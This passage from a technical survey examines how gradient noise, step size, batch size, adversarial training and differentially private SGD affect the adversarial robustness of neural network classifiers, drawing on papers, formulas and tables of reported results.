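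In the 100-cluster example, the attack on the averaging classifier adds 1% of each of the 50 opposite centres. With ordinary ReLU neurons, these additions contribute 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 to the wrong side. If one neuron represents each cluster and p = 3, they contribute only 50 × 0.01³ = 0.00005. The best attack is then to move the input towards a single opposite centre, which takes a perturbation of about 71. For centres of norm 1, Min and Vidal prove that the critical attack size is close to √2/2 for the classifier with one neuron per cluster and p ≥ 2, but close to 1/√k for the averaging classifier.

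These results concern classifiers that Min and Vidal constructed by hand. They conjecture that gradient flow from small starting weights reaches the averaging classifier with p = 1 and the robust one with p from 3 up to some limit. Their argument covers the start of training, when neurons change direction but hardly grow. A neuron with a positive output weight is pulled towards each positive centre that activates it. The strength of the pull is proportional to the cosine of the angle between them, with the cosine raised to the power p − 1. With p = 1, all these centres pull equally, and the neuron turns towards their average. With p = 3, a centre with twice the cosine pulls four times as hard, so the neuron tends to align with one cluster.

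Li and colleagues later proved the conjecture for the ordinary ReLU in a slightly different setting, with fixed output weights. For the polynomial activation, the conjecture is supported only by a partial analysis and experiments. Min and Vidal trained networks of 2,000 neurons on data from ten clusters, using SGD with B = 100 and η = 0.2. The ordinary ReLU network ended close to the averaging classifier, while the network with p = 3 ended close to the robust classifier.

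In experiments on MNIST, networks trained with Adam to separate odd from even digits were more robust to ℓ∞ attacks at higher p, and slightly more accurate on clean images than networks with the ordinary ReLU. But the neurons did not learn individual digits, so the cluster argument does not fully explain the gain.

### Wrong labels as a separate cause

In the cluster theorems, a robust network that fits the training data exists, but gradient flow does not converge to it. When some labels are wrong, there may be no robust network that fits the data. Suppose each cluster in the example has a spread of σ = 0.1 per coordinate, so that two points from the same cluster lie about σ√(2d) ≈ 14 apart. If the network fits a mislabelled training point in a cluster, the line from any correctly classified point in that cluster to the mislabelled one must cross the decision boundary. Every correctly classified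 point in the cluster is therefore within about 14 of an adversarial example, whichever optimiser trained the network.

In *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), Sanyal and colleagues found that as they increased the share of wrong training labels, error under a PGD attack rose sharply, while error on clean test data grew much more slowly. A network that memorises wrong labels can therefore become much easier to attack while losing little ordinary accuracy. Stopping training early reduced both the memorisation and the vulnerability. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports a similar theoretical result, in which fitting noise greatly increases error under attack even though the true model is robust.

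The label-noise SGD of Damian and colleagues has less of this problem, because a network cannot memorise errors that change at every step.

### Do finite steps and mini-batches change the outcome?

The theorems of Vardi, Frei and their colleagues use gradient flow, and Lyu and Li's results for finite steps exclude ReLU because they require a smooth network. *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks* (Schechtman and Schreuder, 2025) covers both ReLU-type activations and mini-batches. It proves that SGD with a constant step size approaches the set of critical points of the normalised margin once the network classifies the data correctly with a positive normalised margin. The networks it studies have no biases, but a hidden-layer bias is equivalent to a weight on an extra input fixed at 1.

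Noise does not prevent this because each example's gradient fades as its loss falls, while the weights keep growing. Later steps turn the weight vector by smaller angles, even if η stays the same. Frei and colleagues show that every KKT point is fragile in their cluster setting. Schechtman and Schreuder do not study robustness, but the two results together suggest that ordinary mini-batch noise would not keep the network from becoming fragile in that setting.

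Two experiments are consistent with this. Min and Vidal's ordinary ReLU network learned the averages despite training with small batches. Vardi and colleagues trained on random points with a batch size of 5,000 and a growing step size. Their largest dataset had about 31,600 points in 1,000 dimensions, far more points than their theorem allows. Even so, at least 92% of the points had scores within 10% of the lowest, and one perturbation much shorter than √d flipped the predictions for all of those. Neither experiment varied the batch size to see whether more noise would help.

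A network can also end up fragile because training stops before it gets close to a robust limit. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, analyse a ReLU network with two neurons and a single input. The training points are −1 and +1, with matching labels, so the best boundary is at 0. Gradient descent with a small step size η converges to this boundary, but after t steps it is still off by roughly C/ln(ηt), where C depends on the starting weights. If C = 1, reducing the error to 0.1 requires ηt ≈ 22,000, and reducing it to 0.05 requires ηt ≈ 485 million.

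A larger constant step size barely helps, because it enters only through the logarithm. Steps that grow as the loss falls can help much more. Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST for 10,000 epochs with SGD and reached a normalised margin of about 0.00018 with η = 0.01. Scaling the step size according to the loss raised the margin to about 0.0012. Faster progress towards a wide margin in weight space helps robustness only if the wide-margin networks are robust, and for the clusters they are not.

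Stopping training before the limit doesn't solve the problem with clustered data either, because Li and colleagues find that the weights already average the clusters after a finite number of steps. If every KKT point is fragile, noise cannot help by leading SGD to a better one. It would have to keep the neurons from averaging the clusters early in training, or stay strong enough later to stop the weights from settling into a fragile direction.

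## How do noise and step size act when SGD trains on adversarial examples?

In adversarial training, SGD's noise persists even when the model fits every training example exactly, because an attack can still raise the loss on those examples. The loss also has kinks where the most damaging perturbation changes, so the usual convergence proofs don't apply directly. The effect of step size is most visible late in training. Robust accuracy on test images rises soon after the step size drops, then declines while the training loss keeps falling. Researchers call this decline robust overfitting and limit it by stopping early, but they have not settled its cause. Batch size seems to matter much less than in natural training.

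### An attack inside every step

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, trained a 28-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with a typical version of adversarial training. For each batch of 128 images, PGD started from random perturbations and took ten steps of size α = 2/255 within an ℓ∞ limit of ε = 8/255. SGD then took one step on the perturbed images. Its step size η started at 0.1 and fell tenfold halfway through the 200 epochs and again at three quarters.

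Finding the worst perturbation exactly is NP-hard, so PGD only approximates it. Gowal and colleagues trained networks with different numbers of PGD steps, adjusting α to match, and tested them all with the same strong attacks.

| PGD steps in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3% | 33.5% |
| 2 | 87.8% | 47.8% |
| 4 | 88.0% | 47.9% |
| 8 | 86.3% | 50.1% |
| 10 | 84.9% | 50.8% |
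| 16 | 85.9% | 51.3% |

Beyond eight steps, a stronger attack adds little. Training against a weak attack can lead to gradient masking instead of robustness.

### How an inexact attack limits convergence

Let F(θ) be the average training loss under the worst perturbations. Suppose for now that F is L-smooth, and that PGD's errors shift the average gradient by a vector of length at most b. For η ≤ 1/L, the calculation behind the basic guarantee then gives

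average over T steps of E‖∇F(θₜ)‖² ≤ 2Δ/(ηT) + Lησ²/B + b².

The first two terms are the same as before. The new term, b², does not shrink with more steps, smaller steps or larger batches. In the earlier numerical example with B = 100, the bound was 0.005. An attack error of b = 0.2 raises it to 0.045, and only a better attack can remove this increase. In 2019 Yisen Wang and colleagues proved a bound with a similar inner-error term. They assumed the loss is strongly concave in the perturbation, which also makes F smooth, but neural networks do not generally satisfy this assumption.

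Without it, F can have kinks. Suppose a model wx predicts a label y, either +1 or −1, from a feature x = 0.1y that an attacker can shift by up to 0.2. If w is positive and not too large, the worst attack moves the feature to −0.1y, and the squared loss is ½(1 + 0.1w)². If w is negative, the worst attack moves the feature to 0.3y, and the loss is ½(1 + 0.3|w|)². The best weight is zero, because the attacker can always reverse the feature's sign.

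The slope of the loss jumps from −0.3 to 0.1 at w = 0. With η = 0.1, gradient descent raises w by about 0.03 whenever it is negative and lowers it by about 0.01 whenever it is positive, so w keeps moving back and forth across zero. Sampling noise doesn't cause this, because every example gives the same gradient. Cutting η to 0.01 makes the fluctuation ten times smaller.

### When the attacker and the model take turns

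The outcome is worse if the model trains to completion against each attack before the attacker responds. In the one-weight example, when the weight is positive, the attacker moves the feature to −0.1y, and the best weight for that data is −10. The attacker then moves the feature to 0.3y, and the best weight becomes 3.33. Because this weight is positive, the attacker moves the feature back to −0.1y, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

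Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues prove in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that adversarial training can also fail to converge in a broader class of linear problems. They call a feature non-robust if the attacker can shift it by at least the size of its average value. After each round, the classifier's weight on such a feature either changes sign or becomes zero. If the data have enough non-robust features and the penalty on the weights is large enough, the weights on these features do not converge to zero, so training does not converge.

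A robust solution still exists. At a Nash equilibrium, neither the attacker nor the classifier can do better by changing alone. Balcan and colleagues show that every equilibrium has the same classifier, which puts zero weight on all non-robust features. At one such equilibrium, the attacker shifts each of these features by its average value, so the feature no longer indicates the label on average. In their experiment on synthetic data, where the attacker and classifier took turns during training, the classifier had perfect clean accuracy but zero robust accuracy, and its weights kept fluctuating. They also prove that directly minimising the worst-case loss leads to a robust classifier.

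Standard adversarial training is closer to direct minimisation than to taking turns, because it computes a new attack for every batch and then updates the weights with only one small step. In the one-weight example, this brings w close to zero. The result of Balcan and colleagues is therefore mainly a reason not to update the weights many times for each attack.

### Gradient noise at a perfect fit

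In linear regression with exact labels, ordinary SGD can converge with a constant step size because its noise vanishes at the true weights θ*. Under ℓ2 attacks of size ε, the loss on an example becomes

½(|θ·x − y| + ε‖θ‖)².

At θ*, this is still ½ε²‖θ*‖² for every example. Close to θ*, the gradient contains a term of the form ±ε‖θ‖x, whose sign depends on whether the prediction is slightly too high or slightly too low. Different examples therefore keep pulling the weights in different directions, however small the errors are.

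In *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, Sabelli (2026) derives the exact path SGD takes for regression and some classification models. Each step uses a new example and an exact worst-case attack. As the number of input values grows, the randomness averages out, and the adversarial loss follows a curve given by a system of differential equations. This holds even for large step sizes.

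The average gradient shows how the attack changes regression. For Gaussian inputs with mean zero and covariance K, it is

∇F = (1 + cε‖θ‖/s) K(θ − θ*) + (ε² + cεs/‖θ‖) θ,

where s is the root-mean-square error on clean inputs and c = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. The ordinary regression gradient is K(θ − θ*), so the first bracket acts as a multiplier on the step size. The second bracket acts as weight decay. With ε = 0.1 and ‖θ‖ = 1, the multiplier is 1.08 at s = 1 but about 9 at s = 0.01. The better the fit, the larger the effective step, and the weights eventually overshoot.

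Sabelli proves that no constant step size guarantees steady progress towards the minimiser of the adversarial loss. If the ratio ‖θ‖/s settles, SGD approaches the solution of ordinary regression with an ℓ2 penalty whose strength depends on s. Larger steps tend to leave a larger error, which strengthens the penalty relative to the data term. In this model, the step size therefore affects which solution SGD reaches as well as how fast it gets there. The analysis cannot show overfitting, however, because SGD uses each example only once.

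### Robust overfitting

In 2020 Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter reported that, late in training, adversarially trained networks often get worse at resisting attacks on test images, even as their loss on attacked training images keeps falling. Their resistance usually starts to decline soon after a drop in step size.

Xu and Zhang (2024), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, observed the same pattern in an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. They used ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255, a batch size of 128 and momentum of 0.9. The step size was 0.1 for 100 epochs, 0.01 for the next 50 and 0.001 for the last 50. Robust error on both training and test images levelled off before the first cut in step size and fell quickly right after it. Robust training error then kept falling, while robust test error rose for the rest of the run.

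Rice and colleagues' remedy is to keep the weights from the epoch with the best robust accuracy. With this change, ordinary adversarial training matched more elaborate methods of the time, and their 34-layer network reached 53.4% accuracy under AutoAttack. One of the more elaborate methods, TRADES, adds a penalty for differences between the predictions on clean and attacked images. Gowal and colleagues later found that TRADES still did slightly better than ordinary adversarial training when both stopped early, at 51.9% against 50.8%.

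Choosing the best epoch on the test set would overstate robustness, so Gowal and colleagues chose it by attacking 1,024 separate validation images. In their runs the peak came shortly after the second drop in step size, and it was brief enough that early stopping could miss it. Averaging the weights during training made the timing less important. After every SGD step, they updated a running average θ′ as follows:

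θ′ ← τθ′ + (1 − τ)θ.

With τ = 0.9975, the average covers roughly the last 400 steps, or about one epoch. Averaging raised robust accuracy from 50.8% to 52.3% and kept it high for about 25 epochs. Averaging doesn't change the training path, so the gain suggests that random fluctuation in the final weights does not help robustness, but it doesn't rule out a benefit from noise earlier in training.

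### Curvature after the step-size drop

Xu and Zhang attribute robust overfitting to the way curvature and noise change after the step size drops. Consider an eigenvector of the Hessian with curvature λ, along which the gradient noise has variance γ. With momentum of 0.9, the weights fluctuate with a variance v that satisfies

λv = 10ηγ / (2 − ηλ/1.9).

These fluctuations add λv/2 to the average loss. The formula holds only if λ is below 3.8/η, which is 38 in the first stage, 380 in the second and 3,800 in the third. As in natural training, a smaller step size lets the weights move into sharper regions.

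Xu and Zhang found that the largest eigenvalues rose about fourfold between epochs 100 and 150, while the gradient noise along the corresponding eigenvectors rose about twofold. The next table applies these ratios to illustrative starting values of λ = 20 and γ = 1.

| Stage | η | λ | γ | λv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drop | 0.1 | 20 | 1 | 1.06 |
| Just after the drop | 0.01 | 20 | 1 | 0.05 |
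| 50 epochs later | 0.01 | 80 | 2 | 0.13 |

Gradient noise therefore grows after the drop, even though the weights fluctuate much less. Xu and Zhang argue that the sudden fall in λv explains the quick improvement in robust error, and that the slow rise afterward explains the later decline. They prove a bound on the expected test loss under attack that includes the sum of ½λv over all eigenvectors.

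The timing fits the explanation, but the bound does not fully support it. In the bound, ½λv is part of the average training loss, and a separate penalty limits how far the test loss can exceed that average. The recorded training loss already includes the effect of the fluctuations, and it falls throughout, so a rise in λv cannot by itself explain why the gap between training and test loss widens. Xu and Zhang tracked the main part of the penalty. It jumped at each drop in step size but stayed roughly constant between drops, while the test error was rising.

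When Xu and Zhang compared adversarial training with natural training, they found that curvature and gradient noise fell almost to zero in the last stage of natural training, as they do when a network fits its data with growing confidence. In adversarial training, the top eigenvalues stayed very large and kept rising. Xu and Zhang argue that a network needs high curvature in a few directions to reach a low adversarial loss.

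They also tested adversarial weight perturbation, a 2020 method related to SAM that shifts the weights as well as the inputs to raise the loss during training. It limited the growth in both curvature and noise and improved robustness on test images, but training loss was higher. This result is consistent with a role for curvature but doesn't prove one, because a method that keeps the network from fitting its training data closely could reduce overfitting for that reason alone.

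### Why kinks could make overfitting worse

Another explanation uses algorithmic stability, which measures how much a trained model changes when one training example is replaced. If replacing an example barely changes the model, its loss cannot be much lower on training data than on new data. Yue Xing and colleagues (2021) and Jiancong Xiao and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to adversarial training.

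Two SGD runs can start from the same weights and draw examples in the same order, one at a time, but use training sets that differ in one of their N examples. With an ordinary smooth loss, the runs stay identical until they draw that example. Each draw of it can then push them apart by up to 2ηG, where η is the step size and G is the largest possible gradient norm. Since the example comes up about once in N steps, its effect shrinks as the dataset grows.

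Kinks add a second source of separation. Xiao and colleagues describe them with approximate smoothness, which requires

‖∇F(θ₂) − ∇F(θ₁)‖ ≤ β‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ + κ.

The constant κ allows the gradient to jump even between nearly equal weights. In the one-weight example, κ is 0.4, twice the attack size. Once the two runs differ at all, every shared example can push them apart by up to another ηκ. Leaving out the factor by which β magnifies earlier differences, the expected distance after T steps is at most about

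ηT(κ + 2G/N).

A larger dataset reduces the second term but not the first, which grows with both the step size and the number of steps.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states a version of this bound for step sizes that shrink at least as fast as 1/t. For large N, its extra term is proportional to T and no longer depends on N. If all its constants were 1, the bound after 78,000 steps would be about 78,000, whereas random guessing among ten classes has a cross-entropy loss of only 2.3. The bound is therefore far too loose to predict the size of the gap. It also does not isolate the effect of the attack, because its constant for the jump stays positive when ε = 0, even though the ordinary loss is smooth under the same assumptions.

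Stability theory does not explain the timing either. In Xu and Zhang's schedule, the step size η times the number of epochs is 10 in the first stage, 0.5 in the second and 0.05 in the third. By the simple formula above, about 95% of the permitted separation has built up before the first drop in step size, but the overfitting appears after it. This does not contradict the bound, which is only an upper limit.

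Zhang and colleagues' benchmark of 229 models trained on seven datasets gives some indirect support for the idea that the worst-case loss widens the gap between training and test performance. Methods that train on random perturbations generally had a smaller gap than adversarial training, though they were less robust to attacks. Averaging over random perturbations avoids the kinks in the loss that come from switching between worst cases, but it also makes the training task easier, which could reduce the gap too.

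### Which robust solution does training reach?

Many classifiers can withstand every attack on the training set but differ in robustness on new data. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024) extends the earlier result on steepest descent in linear models to adversarial training. Each steepest descent method still approaches the smallest weights in its own norm, but those weights must now give every perturbed training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side.

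For a single training example, x = (1, 0.5), the table shows how ℓ∞ attacks change the direction of the final weights and the example's ℓ∞ distance to the boundary.

| Training ε | Gradient descent | Distance | Sign descent | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | 0.83 | (1, 1) | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | (3, 1) | 0.88 | (1, 1) | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | (1, 0) | 1.00 | (1, 0) | 1.00 |

At ε = 0.6 the attacker can reverse the second feature, so both methods give it no weight. Coordinate descent would reach (1, 0) in every row. At the largest ε for which a robust classifier exists, all these methods reach the same solution.

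At moderate ε, however, the choice of method can matter more than in natural training. In simulations with 512 input values, gradient descent and coordinate descent generalised about equally well without attacks. When models were trained on few examples against ℓ∞ attacks of half the largest feasible size, the gap between robust training and test accuracy was over 20 points larger with gradient descent than with coordinate descent.

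The paper's bounds partly explain this. If the true rule gives a weight of 1 to four of the 512 inputs and zero to the rest, the part of the bound due to the attack is proportional to 4ε for coordinate descent and about 45ε for gradient descent. But the 20-point difference arose with a rule that used all the inputs, for which this part is about the same in both bounds.

The optimiser also affected robust overfitting in small neural networks. The paper's networks had one hidden layer and no biases, and were trained to tell handwritten 2s from 7s using 250 images and ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.2. Gradient descent and sign descent both reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images. On test images, robust accuracy was 4.1 points higher with sign descent, averaged over three runs, and it declined late in training only with gradient descent.

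This suggests that robust overfitting could reflect the kind of solution an optimiser favours once it has fitted the attacked training images, a possibility the paper leaves to future work. Gradient noise cannot have caused the difference between the two methods, since both used the full batch. Sign descent is not a general remedy, because it generalised worse in the paper's convolutional networks. SGD also did better than the adaptive methods in most of Khoury's adversarial training runs.

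### Larger batches in adversarial training

If gradient noise helps adversarial training, larger batches should make networks less robust unless the step size rises to compensate. Gowal and colleagues tested four batch sizes, setting the step size to η = max(0.1 × B/256, 0.1), where B is the batch size. They trained networks both on CIFAR-10 alone and with 500,000 extra images labelled by a separate classifier.

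| Batch size | Starting η | η/B | Robust accuracy | With extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.1 | 0.00078 | 50.8% | 56.7% |
| 256 | 0.1 | 0.00039 | 50.7% | 57.6% |
| 512 | 0.2 | 0.00039 | 51.7% | 57.8% |
| 1,024 | 0.4 | 0.00039 | 50.6% | 58.4% |

With training on CIFAR-10 alone, a batch size of 512 gave robust accuracy 0.88 points higher than the usual 128. Because the rule never lowers η below 0.1, the ratio η/B is twice as high at 128 as at the other sizes. Moving from 128 to 256 therefore halves this measure of noise, but robust accuracy hardly changes. The three larger batch sizes have the same η/B, yet their accuracy varies by about a point in no consistent order. With the extra images, accuracy rises with each increase in batch size. Neither column supports the view that less gradient noise makes a network less robust.

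But the differences are small. Ten runs of the standard setting varied by about 0.23 points, and most other entries are the better of two runs, chosen on validation images. The gain at a batch size of 512 is larger than that variation, but the result at 1,024 doesn't suggest a trend in favour of larger batches. Yao and colleagues found that batch size had a far larger effect in natural training, although they tested a wider range of batch sizes, kept the step size fixed and used weaker attacks.

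Batch normalisation makes even the 0.88 points hard to interpret. During adversarial training, the network usually recomputes its batch statistics while PGD searches for perturbations, so the batch size affects both the adversarial examples and the noise in the weight updates.

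## Does noise added to the gradients on purpose help or harm robustness?

Adding noise of the same scale to every weight's gradient has shown no clear benefit for robustness, and large amounts reduce it. The main evidence comes from differentially private SGD (DP-SGD), which clips gradients and adds noise to protect the privacy of the people in the training data. DP-SGD often made small image classifiers easier to attack. Some classifiers trained with it have resisted attacks better than non-private ones, but their clipping limit and step size explain this better than the noise does.

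### Clipping, then adding noise

DP-SGD, which Martin Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016, changes the ordinary SGD step as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of each example in the batch separately. If it is longer than a limit C, shrink it to length C.
2. Average the clipped gradients over the batch of B examples.
3. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC/B to every entry of the average, then step against the result.

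In symbols, with clip for the shrinking and ξₜ for a vector of independent standard normal numbers:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η [ (1/B) Σ clip(∇ℓᵢ(θₜ)) + (σC/B) ξₜ ].

Adding or removing one training example then changes the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor of e^k, apart from a tiny extra probability. A smaller privacy budget k (usually written ε) makes it harder to tell from the trained model whether a particular example was in the data.

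The privacy guarantee depends on σ, the batch size, the dataset size and the number of steps, but not on C or η. A larger C therefore adds more noise without improving privacy.

The noise vector can be much longer than the gradient. With σ = 1.3, C = 1 and B = 256, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.005 per weight. In a network with 400,000 weights, the noise vector is about 3.2 long, while the average clipped gradient is at most 1 long. Training still works because the noise along any one direction is only about 0.005 and tends to cancel over many steps.

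### Noise that never vanishes

*Implicit Bias in Noisy-SGD* (Sander, Sylvestre and Durmus, 2024) describes two differences between batch noise and added noise. Batch noise is a combination of the examples' gradients, so it can only move the weights in directions those gradients span. It also vanishes when the model fits the data perfectly. Added noise is equally strong in every direction and doesn't vanish at a perfect fit.

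The gradient pulls the weights back after each random push where the loss curves upwards, but where the loss is flat, the weights follow a random walk. After T steps, the random walk gives each such weight a standard deviation of η(σC/B)√T. Together, n such weights typically move a distance of η(σC/B)√(nT), which doubles when the number of steps quadruples.

A linear model shows the effect on robustness. Suppose one input is +1 or −1 and equals the target, while 100 other inputs are zero in every training example. All weights start at zero, the loss is squared error, η is 0.05 and the noise added to the gradient is 0.005 per weight. Ordinary SGD brings the first weight to 1 and leaves the others at zero. With added noise, the first weight stays within about 0.001 of 1, but the others drift away from zero.

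| Steps | Norm of the 100 unused weights | ℓ2 distance to boundary | ℓ∞ distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (noise-free solution) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2,500 | 0.125 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| 40,000 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.20 |

The model still classifies all ordinary inputs correctly, so clean accuracy does not reflect the loss of robustness. The ℓ∞ distance falls much faster because an ℓ∞ attack can use all 100 unused inputs at once. Weight decay would limit the drift.

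In *Shape Matters* (2020), HaoChen, Lee and colleagues compare added Gaussian noise with label noise, which an earlier section linked to flat minima. They study a model with output Σvᵢ²xᵢ, where the vᵢ are the weights. They prove that Gaussian noise gives the weights no stable long-run distribution when the true function is zero and there are fewer than a third as many examples as weights. In their simulation, the weights diverged. The model's gradient with respect to its input is the vector of the vᵢ², so the model becomes more sensitive to its input as the weights diverge. Label noise avoids this because it is weaker where the weights are smaller, which draws training towards small weights.

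HaoChen and colleagues found a similar contrast in the ordinary accuracy of a VGG network on CIFAR-100. Adding Gaussian noise to large-batch training improved accuracy by only about 2%, even at the best noise level, while label noise improved it by about 15%.

Adding noise to the gradients doesn't necessarily cancel the effects of the noise from sampling batches. Sander and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet for 72,000 steps with added Gaussian noise but no gradient clipping. At the same level of added noise, small batches still gave better accuracy than large ones, even though the added noise had a larger norm than the batch gradient. They did not test adversarial robustness.

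### A 2026 theory for two-layer networks

Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, analyse DP-SGD on a small convolutional ReLU network with two classes. Each input has two patches, one containing a feature that identifies the class and the other containing random noise. The network applies m trainable filters per class to both patches, and its output weights are fixed.

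They argue that private training raises the loss under attack in two ways. The added noise makes the filters respond to patterns unrelated to the class, and it makes the weights grow, so a perturbation of the input changes the outputs more. For attacks of ℓp size r, they prove that the test loss under attack exceeds their bound on the ordinary test loss by at most a constant times

[ TC/m + √(Td)·σₙ/m + √d·σ₀ ] · r · d^(1−1/p).

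Here d is the number of values in a patch, σₙ is the standard deviation of the added noise per weight, and σ₀ is that of the starting weights. The last factor is √d for ℓ2 attacks and d for ℓ∞ attacks, so the bound also allows more harm from ℓ∞ attacks.

The proof assumes that each batch contains a fixed share of the training set, that the step size is small, and that the features are much larger than both the patch noise and the added noise. It also assumes that the loss on every test example stays above some positive constant.

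The middle term accounts for the harm from added noise. It grows as √T if σₙ is fixed, and in proportion to T if the privacy budget is fixed, because σₙ must then grow as √T. But the formula is an upper limit, so it does not prove that private training is less robust. The noise may also contribute little to that limit. With T = 100, d = 100, C = 1 and σₙ = 0.1, the first term, which comes from the clipped gradients, is ten times as large as the noise term if constants are ignored. Xu and Chen do prove that added noise raises a lower bound on the expected ordinary test loss. That bound also applies to the expected loss under attack, which can't be lower than the ordinary loss, but a higher ordinary loss reflects worse learning rather than greater sensitivity to attacks.

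Xu and Chen's synthetic experiment used 450 training examples with patches of 100 values. As the added noise increased, the loss under a PGD attack rose for some groups of examples. They then trained private networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and weakened the features by padding the images and shrinking them back to their original size. With 75% padding, accuracy on MNIST fell from 97% to 86% on clean images and from 95% to 1% under an attack of 4/255. The accuracy tables include no non-private networks, which padding would probably also make easier to attack. The results support the claim that private networks perform poorly when features are weak, but they don't show how much of the vulnerability comes from the noise added for privacy.

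### Lower robustness in small networks

In an earlier paper, *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020) compared DP-SGD directly with ordinary SGD. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with noise level σ = 1.3, clipping threshold C = 1, batch size B = 256 and learning rate η = 0.05. Clean accuracy was 99.1% with SGD and 96.5% with DP-SGD. Under a 40-step PGD attack of size 0.1, accuracy fell to 80.4% with SGD and 60.9% with DP-SGD, so the gap widened from 2.6 to about 20 points. The average estimated ℓ∞ distance to the decision boundary was 15% shorter with DP-SGD. On CIFAR-10, where they trained only the fully connected layers, it was 11% shorter.

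They also lowered the clipping limit C while keeping the noise fixed, and robustness fell. A lower limit shrinks the gradients relative to the noise, so this test does not isolate the effect of clipping.

At large values of C, Tursynbek and colleagues found that accuracy under strong FGSM attacks levelled off, at a higher level for larger C, and they suggested that gradient noise could improve robustness. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger attributed this apparent benefit to gradient masking in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy in Deep Learning* (2021). They trained two small networks on MNIST and attacked only images that each network classified correctly. In one network with σ = 2 and C = 10, PGD's success rate levelled off below 100%. The Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted class, fooled the same network on 98.3% of images with an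 ℓ2 perturbation of size 1, compared with 19.1% for the ordinary SGD network.

The table below gives the perturbation size that the Carlini–Wagner attack needed to make the networks misclassify every image. This attack searches for the smallest ℓ2 change that succeeds. The rows are ordered by σC, which sets the noise per weight at a fixed batch size.

| Training | σC | First network (LeNet) | Second network |
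|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SGD | – | 1.21 | 1.20 |
| σ = 0, C = 1 | 0 | 1.11 | 1.41 |
| σ = 1.3, C = 1 | 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.37 |
| σ = 3, C = 1 | 3 | 1.01 | 1.24 |
| σ = 1.3, C = 5 | 6.5 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| σ = 1.3, C = 10 | 13 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| σ = 2, C = 10 | 20 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| σ = 3, C = 10 | 30 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

With one exception, more noise per weight meant less robustness. The settings in the three rows with σ = 1.3 give the same privacy, but raising C from 1 to 10 cut the perturbation needed for a successful attack by about a fifth in the first network and by two thirds in the second. Compared with ordinary SGD, clipping without noise made the second network harder to attack and the first slightly easier.

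Boenisch and colleagues conclude that private networks are generally less robust. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) repeats this conclusion but misreports two Boundary Attack success rates, 95% and 19%, as results for attacks that reveal who was in the training data.

### Private classifiers that resist attacks

Bu and Zhang (2022) object in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* that C and η can be chosen for robustness without weakening privacy. They took a network pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet images and trained only a final linear layer on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy under a 20-step ℓ∞ PGD attack. "Settings" shows whether they chose C and η for clean accuracy or for accuracy under an attack of 2/255.

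| Training | Settings | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private, budget 2 | Clean accuracy | 92.9% | 33.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Private, budget 2 | Robustness | 89.7% | 81.1% | 68.9% | 39.6% |
| Private, budget 8 | Robustness | 91.2% | 83.0% | 71.1% | 39.3% |
| Non-private | Clean accuracy | 94.6% | 59.6% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| Non-private | Robustness | 94.3% | 79.8% | 53.6% | 8.1% |
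| Non-private, adversarial | Robustness | 93.4% | 89.1% | 83.1% | 67.0% |

The private classifier beat the non-private one at every attack size when settings were chosen for robustness, though only by about a point at 2/255. It was far worse when settings were chosen for clean accuracy. A stronger version of PGD gave almost the same results, but the reported attacks all use gradients, so they do not fully rule out gradient masking.

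The noise is unlikely to have caused the improvement. Raising the budget from 2 to 8 reduces the noise required, yet accuracy rose slightly at 2/255 and 4/255 and barely changed at 8/255. Step size mattered much more. In runs that scaled every example's gradient to the same length, a 32-fold increase in the step size η cut private accuracy at 2/255 from 81% to 27%, while clean accuracy rose from 89% to 93%. Non-private accuracy under the same attack also fell, from 80% to 42%, over a 32-fold increase, so the random walk of the weights cannot be the only cause. The earlier batch-size experiments usually showed the opposite trend, but they trained whole networks rather than one layer on fixed features.

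Bu and Zhang also offer a theory in which clipping alone provides the benefit. They consider a linear classifier for two classes with unequal spread, and train only the constant added to the score. Ordinary training shifts this constant in favour of the more spread-out class, whose examples produce larger gradients. Clipping makes the gradients equal in length, so the two classes balance, and the constant most robust to attack can be a stationary point. But if the classes have equal numbers of examples, the clipped gradients would balance at any other constant too. The argument therefore shows that training can stay at the robust solution, but doesn't show that training will reach it.

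### What would reconcile the results

The conflict remains open, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still lists the opposing findings side by side. Differences in tuning could explain much of it. Tursynbek, Boenisch and their colleagues used the same step size for private and ordinary training, and the worst results came from large values of C, which add noise without improving privacy. Bu and Zhang, by contrast, tuned both kinds of training for robustness.

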